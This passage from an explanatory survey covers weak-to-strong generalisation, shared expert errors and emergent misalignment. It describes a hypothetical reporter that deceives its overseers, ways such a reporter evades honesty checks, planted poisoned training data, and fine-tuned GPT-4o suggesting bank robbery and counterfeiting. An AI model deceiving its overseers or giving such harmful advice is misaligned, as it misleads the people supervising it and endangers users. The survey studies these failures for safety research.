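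Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, later added a version of the loss when training Llama-3 8B and found no clear benefit. They note that this agrees with Burns and colleagues' results for smaller models and with a follow-up by Scherlis and colleagues (2024). The loss reinforces a student's wrong answers as readily as its right ones, so it should help most when the student knows far more than the supervisor.

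### Which mistakes does the student copy?

Burns and colleagues also replaced the small model's mistakes with artificial ones, to see how the kind of mistake affects the student. They took the features that a medium-sized language model computes for each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them as supervisor and student. The supervisor could use only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly.

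| Source of the wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| A classifier with fewer features | The student was hardly better than the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes |
| Correct labels flipped at random, with the same overall accuracy | The student was much more accurate than the labels |
| A classifier with 300 features, with some of its labels then flipped at random | The student was about as accurate as the 300-feature classifier before the flips |

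In the third condition, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The next experiment returned to fine-tuning language models on whole datasets. The researchers started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They chose which ones to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
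- on the questions that this strong model answered correctly with most confidence

The share of the gap that the student recovered varied widely, even though the error rate was the same. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student soon began to copy them, because it only had to learn to reverse its answers to long questions. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. Errors from a real weak model had an intermediate effect, with the student improving for a while and then copying the errors.

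In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. A strong student therefore gains almost nothing from its own knowledge if the supervisor's answer is easier to predict than the right one.

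### How can a student improve on its only teacher?

Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can outperform its weaker supervisor in three ways. Their proofs use models simple enough to analyse exactly.

One is regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. In their first setting, the teacher and student both use ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too small, its coefficients contain noise from its own training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can reduce that noise.

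Suppose the true coefficients have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the teacher's estimates add independent noise that also has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The teacher's mean squared error is then 1 per coefficient. A student that halves the teacher's estimates has an error of 0.5, with 0.25 from shrinking the true values and 0.25 from the remaining noise. But if the teacher had already halved its estimates, halving them again would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.625.

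Moniri and Hassani's theorem has the same limit. The teacher's best penalty is σ²γ, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and γ is the number of input features divided by the number of examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student can't outperform the teacher by this route. If the teacher's penalty is lower and the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small student penalty makes the student better than the teacher. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

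A student can also outperform its teacher because its structure suits the task better. In the second setting, the student's penalty is lighter in one direction, which represents something it learned in pretraining. The closer this direction is to the true answer, the lower the student's error. If it is close enough, the student outperforms even a teacher with the best possible penalty.

In the third setting, small neural networks each take a single training step on a task with an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani compare the task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, whereas logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in any language. The teacher learns only the easy part from its data. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and picks up the easy part from the teacher's labels.

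They prove that the student has both parts after one step, which is weaker than proving that it has a lower error on the whole task. They also warn that training too long on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard part. That would be another reason to stop early, besides the risk of copying the teacher's mistakes.

### Choosing among several weak supervisors

If a student copies some errors and filters out others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a linear model to fixed features. Such a student can reproduce only the part of a supervisor's error that its features can express. When the fit is an ordinary least-squares projection, the squared errors are

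supervisor = inherited part + filtered part

student = inherited part + A

where A is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student therefore outperforms its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A.

In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Errors like these arise if A is 2 and the supervisor's error is the sum of a large part, 4, and a small part, 1. A student that filters out only the large part has an error of 1 + 2 = 3, and one that inherits only the large part has an error of 4 + 2 = 6. In the second case, the supervisor's own answers are more accurate than the student's.

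Unlabelled data cannot show, in general, which supervisor to prefer, however much of it there is. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the correct answers. Each supervisor makes the same predictions in both situations, and so does each student trained on a supervisor's labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other.

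A few correct labels can resolve this. To weight m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 quantities, however many features the student has. Doubling the number of correct labels halves the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights.

Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data, and it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, in which the features change too. As evidence from practice, they cite only Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that students gain more from supervisors whose knowledge complements their own, even after accounting for the supervisors' accuracy.

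### Correct labels on easier problems

When labels on hard problems are unreliable, a developer can train on easier problems that people label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-70B in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps, and tested the model only on hard questions. In the main experiments, they put eight or ten easy questions with answers in the model's prompt rather than training it on them.

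Their measure resembles the performance gap recovered but starts from a different baseline:

(easy data − no data) / (hard data − no data)

Easy data usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard data. The model did as well on college questions with high-school science and mathematics questions in its prompt as with college ones. The benefit fell when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college questions, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

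The baseline matters because a strong model may outperform a weak supervisor without training, as Hase and colleagues observed in their experiments. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the untrained student 70%, and the student trained on correct labels 80%. If training on the supervisor's labels leaves the student at 70%, it has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, even though the training didn't improve its score. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, some students with very weak supervisors performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

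Hase and colleagues then added errors to the labels, always at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a simple classifier using the model's internal features did better on hard college questions when trained on easy questions rather than hard ones. Training on easy data also tended to work better when the hard labels were all correct but cost twice as much.

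Results on chess puzzles were less favourable. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct answers, average accuracy across all puzzles improved, but accuracy on puzzles rated 2000 or above stayed about the same or fell slightly. Easy examples can show a model which task to perform, but they may not help it use more of its ability on the hardest cases.

Some of Llama-2's success could also come from memorization, since Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether the test questions were in its pretraining data. They point out that their results may not hold for problems that nobody can label reliably.

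### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

Developers can often afford some reliable labels, and Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget between these and cheaper, weaker ones. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a label from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the cheaper labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows its average accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions, at the best division of each budget.

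| Budget | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the confidence loss | With two examples in the prompt | Best share of cheap labels (ordinary fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 59% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 69% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 76% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 86% | 88% | 0% |

On a small budget, buying only cheap labels works best, because a few dozen correct ones are too few to train on. Buying only correct labels works best on a large budget, and a mixture works best in between. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 140 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each. Most differences between methods are within run-to-run variation, but the five-point gain from two prompt examples at $65 exceeds it.

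An earlier result from Burns and colleagues suggests why it helps to train on cheap labels first. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal features, using correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, close to the 82% from full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features, even though many of the labels were wrong.

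Stronger models need fewer correct labels. In a separate test on MMLU, 256 correct labels were not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B, but brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. It had already been trained as an assistant, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a very capable model may gain little from thousands of unreliable labels if anyone can supply even a few dozen reliable ones. Weak supervision matters most for tasks where reliable labels can't be obtained.

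### Do small models stand in for people?

Burns and colleagues raise two objections to their own experiments. The first is that small models make different mistakes from people. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write, including their errors, but not the errors of a smaller model. It may therefore copy human mistakes much more easily.

The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes doesn't resolve this objection, because those were the mistakes of small models. The test that included the supervisor's opinion in every question is closer to the case the objection describes, and in that test the students recovered almost none of the gap. But it exaggerates the problem, since a real model has to infer what its supervisor believes. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the analogy with human supervisors of limited ability, such as third-graders labeling data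 for a strong model. Ye and colleagues partly did this, using written solutions and people under time pressure.

The second objection is that the pretraining data may already contain the answers. People have discussed questions like those in SciQ online, so the student may have been trained on correct answers from people who knew more than the supervisor. A model that surpasses all human experts at some task would have had no such text to learn from, and weak labels might not bring out its knowledge as easily.

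Burns and colleagues report an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that named 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The students used features from DINO, a family of vision models trained on unlabeled pictures. The stronger student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. A weaker student recovered 58% of its corresponding gap.

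A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without pretraining on labelled answers. The experiment only partly answers the objection, because people can easily name everyday objects and DINO's features already separate many of those objects. It doesn't test whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that no person has.

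## What happens when experts share the same mistake or bias?

A student model tends to copy mistakes it can predict, and a mistake is especially easy to predict when all the experts make it on the same kind of problem.

### Why more data does not help

Suppose many experts estimate a quantity. Each estimate is off by a shared bias b, plus a random error with variance σ² that is independent of everyone else's. The average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

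b² + σ²/n

If experts share a bias of 3 and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 10, the expected squared error of their average is 109 for one expert, 10 for a hundred and just over 9 for a million. Adding experts reduces only the part caused by independent errors, so the total never falls below 9.

The same problem arises when a model learns to answer questions. It could learn to give the true answer and treat the experts' mistakes as random slips, or it could learn to give the answer the experts would give. These rules differ only where the experts are wrong, and there the demonstrations support copying the experts.

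Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, develop this argument with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which works out what the security camera will show, and a reporter, which learns to answer questions about the diamond from examples that people have labelled. They want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which passes on what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. It could instead become a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Whenever the people labelling the videos make a predictable mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

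A small calculation shows how few shared mistakes it can take to make a learner favour the copying rule over the truth rule. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth rule, then sees problems about breakages, like the café's bottles. Under the truth rule, experts make mistakes 30% of the time, spread evenly over thirty wrong numbers, so each wrong number has a probability of 1%. Under the copying rule, experts subtract the breakage from every crate 95% of the time. Each demonstration with that misreading is therefore 95 times as likely under the copying rule as under the truth rule.

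| Demonstrations with the same misreading | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the truth rule |
| 1 | about 11 to 1 for the truth rule |
| 2 | about 9 to 1 for the copying rule |
| 3 | about 857 to 1 for the copying rule |

Correct answers to other problems don't change these odds, no matter how many there are, because both rules predict them equally well. A correct answer to a breakage problem would be evidence for the truth rule, but experts who share the misreading rarely give one.

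Neural networks don't calculate odds this way, but the example fits the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which student models first improved on a weak supervisor and then began to copy it.

Even if the people labelling the videos never make a mistake, both reporters have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one the training method tends to find. Christiano and colleagues consider this the deeper problem and labelling errors secondary. They expect that developers can make errors rare, and that a method which favours the direct translator under perfect labels would still favour it if there were a few mistakes. They note that Yudkowsky disagrees and expects labelling errors to be a central obstacle for very capable models.

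The tolerance may be small. In one of their examples, a learner that needs just 10,000 examples to find the honest reporter can safely tolerate only error rates well below 1 in 10,000. The audited tests that specialists wrote had error rates over a thousand times as high, although not all of these errors were systematic.

### A planted rule of wrong answers

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, planted a shared mistake in the GSM8K word problems. For questions containing words such as "percent", "ratio" or "fraction", they multiplied the final answer by 1.25. Each altered demonstration kept the original working, then added a scaling step and gave the scaled answer.

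They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct solutions for 500 steps, then on a mixture of 1,164 altered demonstrations and 1,746 correct ones. The table shows averages over five runs, with accuracy measured against the true answers.

| Steps on the mixture | Training loss | Accuracy on percentage, ratio and fraction questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
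| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 5.8% | 69.9% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

A developer watching only the training loss would have thought the run was going well. Only 40% of the demonstrations were wrong overall, but every demonstration for the affected type of question was wrong, so the model had no correct examples of that type to learn from.

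The rule was unusually easy to learn because it is far more regular than most human misconceptions and each altered demonstration stated it explicitly. The experiment also can't show that the rule lowered the model's accuracy on the other questions. By the end of training, the model had made about 22 passes over a small dataset, which could have lowered its accuracy even if every solution had been correct.

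In a second version, the model's own answers influenced its later training data. After 200 steps on the altered demonstrations, the model answered all 1,164 affected training questions again every 500 steps. For a random fifth of the questions, the researchers then used the correct demonstration if the model's answer was close to the true number, and the altered one if it was close to the scaled number. If it was close to neither, they left the current demonstration in place.

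Under this procedure, accuracy on the affected type of test question fell from 31.0% after 200 steps to 13.4% after 1,700, while the training loss fell from 0.133 to 0.022. The procedure could have repaired the data, because a question had a chance to regain its correct demonstration whenever the model answered it correctly. But if the model was also right about 31% of the time on the training questions, the first update would have restored only about 6% of the demonstrations. Training on the rest continued to teach the wrong rule.

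The feedback didn't speed up the decline, since constant errors had already reduced accuracy to 11.3% after 1,000 steps. The model also could not introduce new mistakes, because its answers were used only to choose between two existing demonstrations, whereas a system that trains on solutions it writes itself can.

Testing a model on held-out data from the same source might not reveal a systematic fault. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with real chest X-rays and correct labels. They selected the images so that every patient with an enlarged heart was X-rayed from the front and every healthy patient from the back. A model trained on these images scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern and about 40% on images with the reverse pattern.

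Other experiments in the same work show that extra data can help when it comes from near the error. In a simulated search for the best experimental settings, a model wrongly ranked one region above another in 19 selected runs. Adding five correct observations from near the underrated region fixed all 19 rankings, while adding ten from random places fixed none. However, the researchers knew where the error was, and developers who share their experts' misconception do not.

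### Common misconceptions

Human misconceptions can enter a model during pretraining, before it sees any demonstrations. If most people who write about cracking knuckles say it causes arthritis, a model that predicts their text well will repeat the claim. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions designed to measure these "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because people often write them.

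The large models of the time were much less truthful than people when their prompts contained no examples. The study concluded that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem.

Those scores are a poor guide to current assistants, which have had much more training after pretraining. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2021 and later models may have seen the answers. *TruthfulQA* also cautions that a good result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field. Its questions need no specialist knowledge, so they cannot reveal the mistakes that doctors or engineers share.

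### Where do cognitive biases come from?

Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. Language models often show similar biases, which could come from pretraining text or from fine-tuning demonstrations.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) suggested that the biases came from fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models showed stronger biases than their base models. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases by comparing a model's choices on matched prompts. To test anchoring, they asked the model in one prompt what share of a budget to allocate, and in the other they first asked whether the share should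 be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the usual human bias.

The table shows scores for two models before and after their original fine-tuning. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

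| Bias | OLMo-7B before | OLMo-7B after | T5-11B before | T5-11B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning clearly brought out biases that the base models barely showed. To find out whether the demonstrations had caused these biases, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of the two base models on its own dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then checked which models ended up with similar biases.

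Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same demonstrations did. OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments. On both measures, most versions of OLMo still scored negative and most versions of T5 still scored positive, whichever dataset they learned from. The same overall pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

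The groups of models were not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other, has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on demonstrations and 0.014 for random groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so grouping by pretraining captures more than differences in training text. Where OLMo's bias score was negative, it leaned the opposite way from people, so it cannot simply have copied the usual human bias.

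Neither dataset was designed to contain a particular bias, which limits what the swap can show about expert demonstrations. Ordinary, mixed demonstrations may do little to change a model's existing tendencies, but the same error in every demonstration of one kind can change its answers completely, as the planted rule did in *Stable but Wrong*. Experts who share a bias with the pretraining text are a harder case, because their demonstrations reinforce what the model has already learned.

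### Does the model still know the right answer?

A model that repeats an expert's mistake may still have worked out the right answer internally. In *Stable but Wrong*, the altered demonstrations kept the original steps and changed only the end, so the trained model may often have calculated the true number before scaling it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used 12 datasets to test whether models trained to give wrong answers still represent the right ones internally. The researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the right answer using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes usually found it, especially in the middle layers, even when the model's written answer was wrong, so fine-tuning had not erased that information.

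The experiment favoured the probes in one respect, because the models still had to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent, so training encouraged them to keep the right answer available. If every expert makes the same mistake in every context, training never rewards the right answer. The model may never have learned it either if the people who wrote the pretraining text had the same misconception.

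A probe trained on labels from mistaken experts may learn to detect what the experts believe instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a probe that read answers from a model's features. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those where a familiar idea, such as whether a diamond is in a room, corresponds to a very complicated pattern in the model.

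They looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels equally well. The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, also invited ideas from the public and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. The table shows four of these families.

| Proposal | How the reporter could still avoid telling the truth |
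|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It picks at random among the situations that would look the same to a person |
| Penalise a reporter that is useful for predicting what people believe | It simulates a person in a scrambled form that no other model can easily use |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
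| Penalise a reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person would believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |

These counterexamples describe hypothetical models. The center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a proposal that fails this standard could still help with real models.

### Why systematic error worries safety researchers

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a plan for AI agents to take over research on making more capable AI systems safe. Much of this research requires judgement, such as deciding how much a laboratory test shows about a model's behaviour in real use. The paper argues that people are systematically wrong about some of these questions, so agents that learn from human judgements will be wrong about them too.

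Human review may not catch the resulting errors. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, which removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes that reviewers don't know to look for.

Shared errors also make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies all find a new model safe. Each would always reach this result for a safe model, and would reach it half the time for a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, their combined result is 1,024 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would find any model safe. The combined result is then only about ten times as likely for a safe model. An eleventh study with the same assumption would hardly change that ratio.

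Whole scientific fields have shared mistakes before. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected this belief, which surveying more physicists could not have done. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear evidence of a mistake might be a dangerous model already in use.

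This argument is about future systems, and it depends on how often people's judgements are wrong in the same direction. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-dependent judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. They consider the psychology of these judgements strikingly under-examined, so the size of the problem is still uncertain.

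### Proposals to reduce shared errors

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists giving more weight to confident judgements as one of several ways to get better supervision from fallible people. In a common scheme, an answer given with confidence c has a weight of log(c/(1 − c)). Suppose two experts answer 28 to the bottle problem with 60% confidence, and a third answers 43 with 90% confidence. The total weight is 0.81 for 28 and 2.20 for 43, so the right answer, 43, wins. If the first two experts are also 90% confident, 28 wins by 4.39 to 2.20. Confidence weighting therefore helps only if people who share a misconception are less confident than people who don't.

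Pooling judgements from several people doesn't remove a bias they share, so pooling works better if they have different training and sources of information. Christiano and colleagues recommend using people who might make different mistakes, along with a small set of very carefully checked labels.

Deliberation lets people discuss a question before they judge it. One person who notices that the bottles broke only once can correct the whole group, which no method of counting votes could do. But a confident speaker can also persuade the others to accept a mistake, and then their judgements are no longer independent. UK AISI notes that discussion can greatly affect a group's accuracy, but treats the effect on a trained model as an open question, as it does for confidence weighting and pooling.

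In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out. Unlike the other three proposals, debate has already had several trials with human participants. UK AISI describes early studies at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments with hidden flaws. Researchers then proposed a form of cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments have not used it. A newer version, prover–estimator debate, is meant to address hidden flaws and has theoretical support, but UK AISI lists testing it with human participants as future work.

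A shared bias can undermine debate because the judge may have it too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in methods like debate. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, would help whichever debater defends the shared mistake. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) presents debate design as a partial remedy that can limit the damage from such errors. He discusses design choices such as when to consult people and how to train them as judges.

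Bowkis and colleagues describe a further difficulty with debate and similar methods, which break a hard question into easier ones. Some of the easier questions still need judgement, and errors in the answers may be correlated. Current methods have no good way to combine such answers.

Christiano and colleagues suggest instead changing the training loss so that it does not penalise every departure from the human answer. The model generates a second answer for comparison, and a person penalises the first only if it is unambiguously worse. An honest answer is then not penalised when the person is unsure. A separate AI critic could also point out how the person might be wrong, so that fewer doubtful answers are penalised. However, a person who firmly holds a misconception and rejects the critic's objections would still penalise a correct answer.

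Any such method needs a test in which the right answer is known. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that a specialist can check but a non-specialist can't, with non-specialists acting as the fallible supervisors. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results the AI agents haven't seen. The first kind of test could show which methods help people overcome mistakes that specialists would recognise, but not which ones help with mistakes that specialists share.

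## Do faulty demonstrations change behaviour outside their subject?

Some faulty demonstrations cause errors only in their own subject, as when a model learns a wrong rule for percentages and gets percentages wrong. Others have much wider effects, and a model trained on them may recommend crimes to a user who asked about an unrelated subject. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on faulty examples from one narrow subject.

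### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether other subjects had the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones had more technical detail.

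The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

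Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not, so training on a narrow subject was not enough to cause it. Subtle errors, which a reviewer is most likely to miss, were at least as harmful as obvious ones. They had a slightly stronger effect, though part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

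### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the code mixture it appeared only when 75% of the responses were insecure. With 5% wrong answers, neither mixture produced any misaligned responses. Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a safe limit, since people who deliberately poison training data have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

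The share of wrong answers seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. Training on a random 5% of that advice, about 295 examples, had a slightly stronger effect. The 5% mixture of health answers contained about as many wrong examples, but also 5,700 correct ones. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that correct demonstrations weaken the effect.

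Paulo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether all bad examples are equally harmful. They estimated each example's influence with a formula that predicts how the model's behaviour would change if that example counted for slightly more in training:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here φ measures how misaligned the model's answers are, ℓ is the loss on the example, and ∇ is the gradient, which describes how each quantity changes with the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss and determines how far the parameters would move. An example has high influence if the parameter change that makes its text more probable also makes misaligned answers more probable.

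To check the estimates, the researchers retrained the model on different parts of the data. Removing a random 20% of the career advice hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The difference was greater with small training sets. Training on one selected 5% of the bad data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% led to a rate of only 20%.

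Some of this variation reflects how well the model learned the bad advice itself. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, it gave bad advice within the training subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

These scores would be hard to use for cleaning data in advance, because calculating them requires answers from a model that is already misaligned, and the most influential examples differ between models. WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful text, predicted only part of the examples' influence.

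### Why does the effect spread?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them to see which affected misalignment.

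The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. Several of the other powerful features related to sarcasm.

One proposed explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. If the model is then trained to predict bad advice, it can lower its loss by giving more weight to the kind of speaker who would give that advice. That kind of speaker also says other harmful things, so the change affects the model's answers on other subjects too.

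The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the demonstrations were wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared. A model can therefore pass a test of its answers even though its internal activity has already shifted. Developers could perhaps use the feature as an early warning.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model generalises predictably from its training data, most strongly to similar prompts, rather than taking on an evil persona. To test this, they measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The trained model's answers tended to be less evil the greater this distance was, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

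The correlation probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported it for the layer of each model where it was strongest.

They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. In one case, they turned bad medical advice into code. The user asked for a function about eligibility to donate blood, and the response contained the same false rule. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Advice had the stronger effect, perhaps because the test questions also resemble requests for advice. This may partly explain why insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

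The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest, because a shift towards malicious speakers could still be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Their results more seriously challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one internal cause. In OLMo, bad medical advice and bad financial advice caused very similar internal changes (cosine similarity 0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code caused unrelated ones (−0.04). A detector built from one kind of faulty data might therefore miss the effects of another.

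### Do honest mistakes have the same effect?

The wrong answers in these experiments differ from an expert's ordinary mistakes in two ways. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice because the researchers asked for wrong answers, so even the subtle errors were deliberate. And in most of the tests, every demonstration was wrong. A few experiments used more natural material or changed the context in which the fault appeared:

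| Demonstrations | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Mathematics answers that GPT-4o wrote to be wrong | Yes |
| Mathematics answers that people got wrong | Under 1%, leaving out incoherent models |
| Insecure code from real software projects | Under 1%, leaving out incoherent models |
| People's most downvoted answers to chemistry questions | Yes |
| People's most upvoted answers to the same questions | Yes, but less |
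| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching purposes | Little or none |
| Harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and books | Yes |

The two rows on mathematics, both from Wang and colleagues, come closest to comparing deliberate errors with honest ones. Every answer in both sets was wrong, but only the deliberate errors produced clear emergent misalignment. The honest errors, which people made, also left the toxic persona feature largely inactive. However, the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as in why they were wrong.

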